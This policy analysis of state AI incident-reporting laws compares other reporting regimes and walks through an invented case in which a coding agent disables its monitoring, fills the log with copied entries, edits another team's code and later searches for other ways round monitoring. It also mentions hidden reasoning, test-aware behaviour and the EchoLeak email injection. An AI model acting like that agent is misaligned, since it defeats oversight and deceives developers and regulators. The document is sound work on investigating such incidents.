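In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. *Corporate self policing and the environment* found no such effect when it compared all 551 companies that used the policy over two years with 551 companies that the authorities had already caught breaking the law. But the second group had probably been inspected more often than most companies, so the comparison provides little evidence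 about companies that nobody inspects.

AI developers may be just as selective, and a state could receive many prompt, accurate reports about minor matters. Their incentives differ, though, because the EPA's programme is voluntary and reduces penalties for companies that disclose, whereas the AI laws require incident reports and offer no such reduction. The AI laws also lack the inspections that, on Short and Toffel's evidence, helped to prompt disclosures to the EPA.

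### Medical devices

Reports about medical devices are a closer match, because the law requires them. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that one of its devices has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic et al., 2025) compared when manufacturers said they had learned of each event with when the FDA received the report, using 4.4 million reports filed between September 2019 and December 2022.

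Manufacturers filed 71% of the adverse event reports on time and about 14% late, and the remaining 15% had missing or impossible dates. The late reports included 1,004 reports of deaths, and two-thirds of them arrived after more than six months. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a total of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, which is possible only if every report without a usable date was late. About 600,000 reports are known to have been late.

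Among the reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports. Poor reporting by a few companies distorts part of the record even in an industry of 3,000 manufacturers. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so poor reporting by one of them could distort most of the record.

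The study measures lateness, so it can't count events that manufacturers never reported. Surveys of health professionals give a rough idea of how many events manufacturers never hear about. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled results from several thousand people and found that about 45% had come across a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The figures come from partly different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so the gap is approximate.

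Software failures may be even harder to catch through reports. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about products classed as software among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019. There may have been few such products, and they may have worked well. But people may also notice a broken infusion pump more readily than a wrong output on a screen, and that difficulty would affect AI too.

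Everhart and colleagues recommended more active FDA enforcement to deter late reports, according to MedTech Dive, but they did not test whether it would. An editorial published with the study went further and argued for active surveillance, in which researchers look for harm in routine medical records instead of waiting for a manufacturer to report it. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a developer's logs of what its models did, which no state agency has an express right to see.

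### Nuclear plants with inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assigns resident inspectors to every nuclear power plant, but it still gives managers incentives to report safety concerns themselves, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) showed that operators still failed to report defects. Of two overlapping rules, one required operators to report a defect in a safety-related part if it *could* create a substantial safety hazard, and the other required them to report certain events, including the actual loss of a safety function. A defective pump might fall under only the first rule because plants have backup equipment.

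NRC staff reviewed ten months of event reports and found 24 that pointed to defects operators had not reported under the defect rule. The inspector general's team searched separately and found 11, though NRC staff agreed with only five. The team also read control room logs from three reactors. For every failure of a safety-related component that operators had reported, the logs indicated several more that fell below the threshold for an event report. The Christian Science Monitor's *Do US nuclear plants have defective parts* quotes the audit as saying that operators of at least 28% of the country's reactors did not normally report a defect unless both the defect rule and the event-reporting rule required it.

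The operators had described many of the defects in other reports to the same agency, so this does not look like a cover-up. The inspector general blamed unclear and contradictory rules, and found that the NRC's routine inspections did not include checking whether operators reported defects. Inspectors had spotted the problem at one plant in 2009, which prompted the wider search. Some of the audit's recommendations were still open in April 2017 (Ordaz, 2017, *Status of Recommendations*).

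On-site inspectors were therefore not enough to make operators report everything, because nobody had told the inspectors to check the reports. Their presence did give the NRC event reports and logs to compare with the defect reports when it looked. A state AI agency would have only what the developer chose to send.

The confusion between what could happen and what did happen also appears in SB 53, which requires a developer to report an escaped model only after someone is hurt. An AI company's lawyers must reconcile overlapping state and European rules, and the people applying those rules have far less experience than nuclear operators had in 2011. AI developers also lack settled standards for deciding whether a model has deceived them, while nuclear engineers have decades of agreed standards for what counts as a failed pump.

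### Aviation's protected reports

In US aviation, one agency collects reports of near misses and another punishes violations. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1976, takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others about hazards and their own mistakes. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes the reporter's identity before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

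People have filed more than two million reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA uses them to warn airlines and the FAA about hazards such as confusing runway markings. Nobody knows what share of incidents these reports represent. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because a rise in reports might mean more danger or just more willingness to report. The system also provides no evidence that inspection raises the reporting rate, since it gets its reports by promising not to punish the people who file them.

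The AI laws keep incident reports confidential but offer no such leniency, and they put the duty to report on the company. An engineer whose own error let a model out of its test environment has no official place to admit it without risking blame. A neutral body could collect such accounts, which might reveal dangers that the statutory definitions miss. But anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same kinds of aircraft into the same airports, so NASA can remove a name and still have a useful report. There are so few frontier developers that a description of an incident might identify the company, and perhaps the team.

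### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation also provides a disastrous example of a regulator relying on a company to check its own product. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and documented several cases in which these employees failed to alert the FAA to potential safety problems. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need. As a result, the manuals and training materials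 for U.S. airlines did not mention the flight-control software MCAS.

The FAA had more power over Boeing than any state has over an AI developer. It could demand data, inspect factories and refuse to certify the aircraft. But its experts did not know everything the aircraft's software could do, so they could not ask the right questions about it. An AI regulator that reads only a company's summary would have a similar problem.

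Frontier developers have less to gain than Boeing did by misleading an agency. Boeing needed the FAA's approval before it could sell the aircraft, which gave its staff a strong motive to minimize the agency's questions. Frontier developers need no state approval to release a model, but they may still want to avoid a lawsuit or a stricter law.

### Who uncovers wrongdoing

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines who exposes fraud when a company's own reports fail to. It covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also found a good number.

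No single group caught most of the frauds, which counts against any system that relies on one kind of witness. Employees might matter more in AI, because fraud at a listed company eventually shows up in its accounts or share price, while an incident inside a laboratory may not. The study could include only frauds that someone discovered.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblower cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers sought 58 pieces of information about each case from interviews and press reports. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range that allows for either answer.

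| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The employer unjustly dismissed the whistleblower | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed the person's career | 43–57% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The first report went to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
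| The last report went to someone outside | At least 83% |

Half of these whistleblowers first reported internally, and most eventually reported outside their organization. This supports SB 53's requirement for an internal channel, but also suggests that such channels often fail to resolve the concern. At least 40% of the whistleblowers reported despite doubting that anyone would act. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues had the same doubt and kept quiet.

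The sample contains only people who became well known and whose reports eventually had some effect. Selecting for fame probably distorts the anonymity figure most, because a journalist can tell a better story about a named person. It may also inflate the retaliation figure, since a dismissal makes news. Beri and Baker acknowledge these problems and the small sample. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample, chance could make the 57% retaliation figure about 18 percentage points too high or too low.

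Most of the organisations had more than 10,000 employees, and many were government agencies. Frontier developers are generally smaller, and their researchers belong to a close social circle in San Francisco. Beri and Baker expect this to worsen the social consequences of speaking up, which had already discouraged at least 47% of the people in their sample. It might also help a dismissed researcher find another job, if a rival laboratory values their skills more than it fears the publicity.

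### Paying people to report

None of the three AI laws pays whistleblowers. The best-known programme that does is the SEC's, which gives people 10–30% of the money it collects as a result of their information. The reward is available only when the sanctions exceed $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in the year to September 2026 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The average award was about $2.4 million, though a few very large awards can raise that figure. The SEC awarded about $60 million to 48 people the year before.

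These sums attract a lot of tips. The SEC received about 26,000 in 2026, up from 18,000 in 2023, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. Over the same period, the number of enforcement actions fell by 56%, from 784 to 348, so more tips don't guarantee more enforcement. Not all the tips are serious, either. In 2025, two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips. Whistleblower lawyers quoted by Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, say AI is now increasing the number of tips, although they expect some of the extra ones to lead to "compelling" cases.

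A large number of tips doesn't prove that rewards bring in good ones. Dyck, Morse and Zingales provide better evidence. They found that employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where whistleblower rewards were rarely available. The government pays many health care bills, so an employee who exposes fraud can often claim a share of what the government recovers under the False Claims Act. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so the reward may not explain all of this large gap.

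Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample used a procedure that could have paid them, so the sample can't settle whether rewards increase reporting. Beri and Baker rely instead on a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report but found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens their moral reasons for speaking up. They conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh this risk.

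They also answer the objection that rewards encourage false accusations, arguing that a false tip does little damage to the incentive to obey the law unless the agency believes it and punishes an innocent company. That is right about deterrence, but staff still have to spend time reviewing false tips. Critics already consider the SEC's whistleblower office badly understaffed with 30 to 50 employees, and a new state office would probably start with fewer.

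### Rewards under a $1 million cap

The SEC's formula would produce very small rewards under SB 53. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a reward of 10–30% of the maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000. If California also copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, a tip about a single violation would earn no reward.

An employee at a leading AI company may have far more than that to lose. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at stake. At the extreme, Beri and Baker note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses.

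Suppose an employee has $2 million at stake and a 20% chance of losing it by reporting, the low end of the dismissal rate in the 30 cases. The expected loss is $400,000. Suppose also that one in five tips leads to a fine that the state collects. The table shows the expected reward for a tip.

| Fine | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% | Average value of the 30% reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | $100,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
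| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | $300,000 | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| $10 million (an earlier draft of SB 53) | $1 million | $3 million | $600,000 |
| $30 million (later violations in the RAISE Act as first signed) | $3 million | $9 million | $1.8 million |

If the reward were 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million for the reward to cover the employee's expected loss. Raising the percentage would not make the reward from a $1 million fine large enough, because even the whole fine would be worth only $200,000 to the employee on average. Beri and Baker add that the reward should always be smaller than the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit.

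The assumptions are rough, and the result could change. A company might pay fines for several violations, and a junior employee with little equity might find $300,000 very attractive. Most whistleblowers also seem to act at least partly from conscience, so a reward could persuade someone who already wants to speak without covering their whole loss, for example by paying for a lawyer or a year's rent.

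Still, protection is worth more to the employee than the reward in this example. The 30% reward is worth $60,000 on average, while cutting the chance of dismissal from 20% to 10% is worth $200,000, even if the state never collects a fine. Protection may be the only help available to a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine to share.

A state that wanted to pay for tips could separate the payment from the fine. It might offer a fixed sum, or compensate whistleblowers for lost salary and equity, and fund this through a levy on large developers. The SEC pays its awards from a fund filled by penalties from many cases. An AI agency could not count on penalties to sustain a similar fund, because it would have so few companies to fine and the maximum fines are so low.

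## Assessing an incident report step by step

After a developer reports an incident, the state agency has to work out what happened and whether it could happen again. All three laws require the agency to review developers' reports, but none defines what a review involves. Singer and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its management of AI risk for years. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI industry has no standard way of classifying incidents, so two reviewers could sort the same report differently.

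In an invented case, a large developer sends Cal OES this report on 22 March 2027: "On 9 March a model in internal use interfered with its monitoring. We have resolved the matter."

### Receiving the report and finding the gaps

Reports reach Cal OES through its confidential portal. A records officer should give each report a case number, save a copy that nobody can alter, and limit who can open it, since a detailed report could serve as instructions for an attack. The officer should also call a known contact at the company to confirm that the report is genuine. The easiest mistakes are ordinary ones, such as emailing the report to a colleague or pasting it into a rival developer's chatbot.

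Next, the officer checks the report against the legal minimum. The developer has given the date, mentioned internal use and described the event in a few words. It has not explained why the event counts as a critical safety incident, so the agency can send the report back on that ground alone.

A reviewer needs far more than the legal minimum, and Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a template that an agency could adapt. It asks for:

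- the type of report (initial, follow-up or final), with a case number that links them;
- the dates when the incident began, when someone detected it and when it ended, each marked as known, estimated or unknown;
- what the system did or failed to do, without any explanation of why;
- the model's name and version, how the company was using it, how independently it acted and which tools it could use;
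- who or what the incident affected, and how;
- suspected causes, both technical and organisational.

A company can fill in the template early without guessing, because it can mark an answer as unknown and supply it later. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also suggest phased reporting for severe incidents, so that the government can decide quickly whether to respond while the company keeps investigating. The template covers all kinds of AI, with boxes for facial recognition and hiring. For frontier developers, an agency should add fields for the model's permissions, monitoring alerts, test settings and whether the company has saved its logs.

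The template defines the end of an incident as the date the system returned to normal. The European Commission's version leaves the term undefined, so it could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. "Resolved" is just as ambiguous. The developer might mean that the monitoring works again, that staff have switched the model off, or that they understand why the incident happened.

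### Deciding how urgent it is

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for sorting incidents and applies them to ten documented cases. The criteria are meant to identify incidents that call for an international response, so a state would set lower thresholds, but it could ask much the same questions.

| Question | Answer from the two-sentence report |
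|---|---|
| Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Yes |
| Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use? | None apparent |
| Did the incident involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of the developer's control? | Possibly loss of control |
| Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Unknown |
| What harm did it do, and how severe was the harm? | Unknown |
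| Does containing it require work across borders? | Unknown |
| Could permanent damage in one place cause harm elsewhere? | Unknown |
| Was it a near miss that exposed a flaw in other systems? | Unknown |

If the answer to the third question is yes, the case is urgent even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Deciding whether "interfered with its monitoring" amounts to loss of control takes judgement. In one of the ten cases, an autonomous agent's strategy conflicted with what people wanted from it. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, this case was an alert, one level below escalation.

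When in doubt, the agency should treat a vague report as urgent. If it is wrong, it loses a few hours of staff time, but if it wrongly treats the report as routine, the evidence may disappear. Giving vague reports low priority would also give companies a reason to write them. To limit the work, "urgent" need only mean that someone who understands AI systems calls the company the same day and asks it to save its records.

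The criteria excluded three of the ten cases, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. An agency should keep excluded reports searchable, because a later report may show that a seemingly minor event was part of something larger.

### Saving the evidence

The agency should send its request to save records before its detailed questions. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, would devote the first six hours to preserving evidence before anyone interprets it. California's 15-day deadline makes preservation harder, because some records may be close to deletion by the time the agency hears of the incident.

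*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If the developer in the example applied a 30-day limit to its internal logs, it would delete the records of 9 March on 8 April, 17 days after filing its report.

Ezell and colleagues list the causes that each kind of record can help investigators test. The table adapts their list and adds monitoring alerts and test settings.

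| Record | What it can reveal | Who can interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and history of changes | Whether a recent update introduced the behaviour; how to repeat the event | Machine-learning engineer |
| Activity logs: instructions, outputs and actions, with times | What the model did, and in what order | Digital forensics specialist |
| Reasoning trace: the text a model generates while working through a task | Possible reasons for an action | Researcher who studies misleading traces |
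| Permissions and tool records | What the model could reach, and what its tools returned | Security engineer |
| Monitoring alerts, including suppressed ones | When staff could have known | Security analyst |
| Test settings | Whether this was an evaluation, and which safeguards were off | Specialist in model evaluations |

A company may have few records to preserve. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep less documentation because they fear it will be used against them in court. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change is detectable, which matters especially when a model with access to them is suspected of causing the incident.

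### Questioning the company

A reviewer should ask narrow questions and request a supporting record with each answer. When US regulators were unclear about which safety documents they wanted, car makers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, or said the problems had nothing to do with safety. Wei and Heim cite one company that later recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

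For the invented report, a competent reviewer would ask at least these questions:

| Question | Answer that would lower concern | Answer that would raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was it, and is it still running? | A weak model, now switched off | The company's most capable model, still in use with the same access |
| What did it do to the monitoring? | Crashed it, leaving an obvious gap | Disabled it and hid the gap |
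| What task was it doing? | Repairing the monitoring software itself | Something unrelated to monitoring |
| What could it reach while nobody was watching? | One isolated machine | The internet, model weights or other teams' systems |
| How did staff find out? | An alert went off within minutes | An employee noticed by chance days later |
| Has it happened before? | A search of independent records found nothing | Nobody has looked beyond this one session |
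| Which other explanations did you test? | Several, with results | None |
| What does "resolved" mean? | The cause is known, and the fix passed a test that it could have failed | The monitoring is back on |

The developer replies on 26 March that the model was an unreleased coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own. The agent restarted the monitoring program because the program was slowing its work, and monitoring stopped for 40 minutes. The company has since removed the agent's permission to change the program's settings. When the company repeated the task 20 times, the agent did not interfere again.

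The company has not mentioned what the agent did during those 40 minutes, so the reviewer asks for the logs. A busy reviewer might close the case instead, because the company's answer sounds reasonable.

### Reconstructing the event

A forensics specialist compares two logs. The agent could alter the monitoring program's log but not the code server's.

| Time | Monitoring log | Code server log |
|---|---|---|
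| 14:08 | Program blocks an edit to another team's code | No edit |
| 14:10 | Agent runs routine tests | Agent changes the monitoring settings |
| 14:22 | Agent runs routine tests | Agent edits the other team's code |
| 14:50 | Agent runs routine tests | Agent restores the monitoring settings |

The monitoring entries between 14:10 and 14:50 are exact copies of entries from that morning, whereas a simple restart should have left a gap.

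There could still be an innocent explanation, such as the monitoring program filling gaps with old data whenever it restarts. An engineer can check this without access to the model by restarting the program while no agent is running. In the example, the restart leaves a gap, and account records show that the copied entries came from the agent's account. The agent had therefore falsified a log, which made the company's first explanation seriously incomplete.

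Reconstructing an incident can go wrong for mundane reasons. If two servers' clocks differ by five minutes, an effect can appear to come before its cause. An investigator with only the monitoring log would have concluded that the agent spent the afternoon running tests.

### Testing the claimed cause

The company blames the slow monitoring program, but a reviewer can use the three groups of causes that Ezell and colleagues describe to think of alternatives. *System factors* come from how the developer built and trained the model. Perhaps training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any means. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as the agent's permission to edit its own monitoring. *Cognitive errors* are mistakes in how a model handles information, though the term does not imply that it thinks like a person. The agent might have treated the monitoring program as a broken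 part of the software it was repairing. Retraining would address the first explanation, tighter permissions the second and clearer instructions the third.

In the example, the agent's reasoning trace supports the company because it contains the words "monitor is slowing the build, restart it". The trace is a useful lead, but it can't settle the cause, because a trace doesn't always reflect the process that produced a model's actions. Training can make traces less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the bad behaviour.

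An experiment can better test whether the monitoring program's slowness is the cause. The reviewer asks the company to give the same version of the agent the same task 200 times. The monitoring program is equally slow in every run, but it allows the edit to the other team's code in half the runs and blocks it in the other half. If slowness is the cause, the agent should interfere about equally often in both halves.

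Suppose the agent interferes with its monitoring in none of the 100 runs that allow the edit and in 9 of the 100 that block it. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 0.3% of the time. The agent seems to disable its monitoring when the monitoring stops it from finishing a task, which is more worrying than disabling it because the software is slow.

Designing such a test takes someone who knows both machine learning and statistics. A common mistake is to look for a single cause. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination.

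### What remains unknown without the model

Even without access to the model, the agency can establish from two independent records that the AI agent falsified a log, that the agent had permission to change its own monitoring, and that the company's first account left this out.

The agency can't confirm the experiment, because the company chose the tasks, ran the agent and counted the results. A reviewer can request all 200 transcripts but can't tell whether the company ran 500 and discarded the rest. The agency also can't find out whether the agent behaves the same way on tasks the company didn't try. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the same version of the model, either on the company's premises or through a special interface.

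Even access would leave some doubt. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, gives models incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. An agent that behaves well in 100 tests may have done so because it recognised that it was being tested.

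### Judging the fix

The company offered 20 clean runs as evidence that it had fixed the problem. If an agent interferes in a share *r* of runs and a fix does nothing, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs anyway is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

With *r* at 9%, a useless fix would still produce 20 clean runs about 15% of the time. Fifty clean runs would be much better evidence, because a useless fix would produce them less than 1% of the time.

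Rare behaviour is much harder to rule out. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs rule out only rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, so after fifty clean runs the rate could still be as high as 6%. If the company's agents perform 10,000 similar tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean ten incidents a day, and ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 clean runs.

The reviewer should also ask what counts as a clean test. An agent that can no longer change the monitoring settings might try to use an employee's password instead. Suppose the company runs 300 more tests and this time counts failed attempts. The agent never succeeds, but in 12 of the tests it looks for another way to turn off the monitoring. The company has blocked one route without changing the agent's tendency to look for others. The reviewer records the incident as contained but unresolved and asks for a follow-up report.

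Outsiders rarely get this much information. In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft patched it, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices omitted what an investigator would need to judge whether the patch was adequate, including activity logs, reasoning traces and a record of changes to Copilot's defences.

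An agency could go further and help design the fix. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency help amend a developer's security and safety procedures after an incident. That would give the agency more influence, but officials who helped write a fix might be reluctant to conclude that it had failed.

### Warning others and keeping a record

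Suppose the monitoring program in the example is a commercial product that other developers also use. The agency should tell the manufacturer first, so it can prepare a fix, and then the other users. They need to know that an agent with access to the settings can disable the program and fill the log with false entries, but they don't need the name of the company or model involved. Attackers may learn about the flaw from an early warning before anyone has fixed it, but a delay leaves other companies exposed, so this job suits someone with experience disclosing software vulnerabilities.

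California's law allows the state to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the text. The list does not include other developers, so Cal OES would probably have to write its own warning to them instead of forwarding the report.

Companies can also warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear exactly how the companies use this agreement.

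The last task is to record the case for the anonymised annual report that Cal OES must send to the governor and legislature. The public cannot obtain the incident reports themselves through records requests, as CalMatters (2025) reported, so careless record-keeping could mislead almost everyone who relies on the annual figures. An entry reading "monitoring fault, resolved" would repeat the company's original claim. A better one would separate what the agency confirmed from what it took on trust:

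- **Event:** an agent in internal use falsified a monitoring log; two independent records confirm this.
- **Cause:** probably a blocked task; only the company has tested this.
- **Fix:** partial; the agent still tries other routes.

If these details would identify the company, the agency can publish the case under a broader heading and keep the full record for its own use.

### Testing a tip without exposing its source

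In April an employee tells the Attorney General's office that the same agent had tampered with its monitoring twice in January and that managers knew. Only four people know about the January events, so asking the company directly could expose the employee.

The investigator should first ask the employee how many people know, and whether any document they have shared could be traced to one person's copy. The company should never see the tip's wording or attachments. The agency can, for example, request a list of every monitoring failure since the start of the year, which would cover January without pointing to it. It could send the same request to every developer. In this case, the March report provides an ordinary reason to ask about earlier incidents. Without such a reason, a sudden request might suggest that someone has talked, so an agency can protect its sources better by asking for these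 lists every quarter.

If the company lists the January events, the agency has its evidence and does not need to mention the tip. If the company leaves them out, the agency can request the code server's logs for the whole quarter and look for the same pattern of changed settings. It can also compare the tip with the company's internal-use risk summary. Leaving an event out of the filings is not necessarily a violation, because the event may not have met the legal definition. A written statement that nothing happened is much more serious than an omission if the logs contradict it.

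In California, the Attorney General receives covered employees' reports while Cal OES holds the companies' filings, so the two offices must cooperate to match them. The law allows the Attorney General to pass on employees' reports after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. That list does not include the risk of exposing the employee, so the Attorney General's staff should send Cal OES a summary without identifying details.

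Anonymity makes every step of the assessment harder. Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up impossible. A two-way anonymous channel, like the one SB 53 requires companies to have for internal reports, would partly solve this by allowing follow-up.

A tip can be useful even when the company has already reported the incident. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, in which employees of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added details to another 7% that came from other sources.

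Members of the public rarely know which model they were using, and they can fake screenshots. OpenAI lets users attach a conversation's ID to a complaint so the company can find the matching log. An agency could ask the public for the same ID and, with the person's consent, have the company preserve the log. The agency should also ask developers about the complaints they receive directly. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency.

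### Finding patterns across companies

Each developer sees only its own incidents, so only someone who sees all the reports would notice an unusual cluster across companies. For example, six developers together might normally report one case of tampered monitoring per quarter, and then five of them might report one case each in the same quarter. Each of the five could honestly call its case a one-off, but if incidents occur independently and at the usual rate, five or more in a quarter should happen only about 0.4% of the time.

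The increase might have a harmless explanation, such as companies getting better at detecting tampering or using many more agents. The agency therefore needs to know not only how many incidents each company reports, but also how much the company uses its agents and whether its monitoring has changed.

SB 53 has no procedure for combining related incidents that are individually too small to report, whereas European financial rules require a firm to assess computer failures with the same root cause together. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing this for AI incidents that share a technical, capability-related or contextual cause. In the example, the five companies might use the same monitoring product, their newest models might all have become able to falsify logs, or they might all let agents edit their own monitoring. A reviewer can spot such a link only if the companies answer the same questions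 in a consistent format. Sidhu and colleagues therefore want machine-readable reports, so that analysts can reclassify old cases when they discover a new kind of failure.

California, New York and Illinois could each give the same incident a different case number, and an analyst might count it three times. A shared incident number would avoid most double counting. US cybersecurity reporting is already much more fragmented, with 22 federal agencies imposing at least 45 requirements, some of which overlap.

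Many of the most useful clues will come from near misses, which the laws mostly do not require companies to report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that voluntary channels generally suit these better than formal reports. Wei and Heim's finding that fear of penalties discourages people from reporting to a regulator offers some support for this. But voluntary channels work only if companies join. When the US rail regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. There are few enough frontier AI developers that an agency could approach each one personally.

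The agency can also use one company's report to find incidents elsewhere. According to Matias and Zhang, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that same July on 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs. After the invented March report, Cal OES could describe the copied log entries to every frontier developer, without naming the company, and ask each to search its own records for the same thing.

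## Staff, money and powers a state agency needs

A state would need an engineer, a forensics specialist and someone who understands statistics to review the hypothetical March report properly. California's governor proposed two new posts at Cal OES for 2026–27 to handle all its duties under SB 53.

### What the agencies have now

The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists a proposed Cal OES budget of $3 billion and 1,914 posts, of which SB 53 accounts for two posts and $618,000 a year. The money is meant to set up channels for incident reports and internal-use risk summaries. The agenda doesn't mention investigating these submissions. Legislators had no estimate of Cal OES's costs when they considered the bill, because amendments came too late. The subcommittee left the proposal open in March 2026, so the final figures may differ.

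Within Cal OES, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the reporting portal. Its knowledge of network intrusions is useful when an AI agent breaks into someone's servers, but less useful for explaining why the agent did so. Singer and colleagues note that Cal OES has recruited at least one specialist in frontier AI policy, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford. The Cal OES page for the portal gives no count of reports received, but the agency's first annual report, due in 2027, should include one.

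The same budget proposed more for California's Attorney General, whose Department of Justice would get eight posts for SB 53, costing $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. It also proposed four posts to enforce a separate AI transparency law. The department asked for three posts to pursue illegal online gambling and expected those three to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight posts would support three to five cases at a time, and the suit against OpenAI could occupy much of the team.

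New York has budgeted more money, $10.4 million for the RAISE Act's computer systems and staff, but has not said how large its DFS office will be, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua in *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September 2026 it made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Gilman was previously the top lawyer and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a compliance technology company. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that other DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law and that more full-time hires would follow.

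DFS has opened its registration portal and told developers to file internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The National Law Review's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act* (2026) includes that guidance but mentions no draft rules. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security must be ready for registrations and incident reports in January 2027, but has another year before the first frameworks and audits are due. The agency also runs the state's nuclear safety programme, so it has experience supervising a dangerous industry, but its reactor specialists would need help to read an AI agent's logs.

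### Who pays

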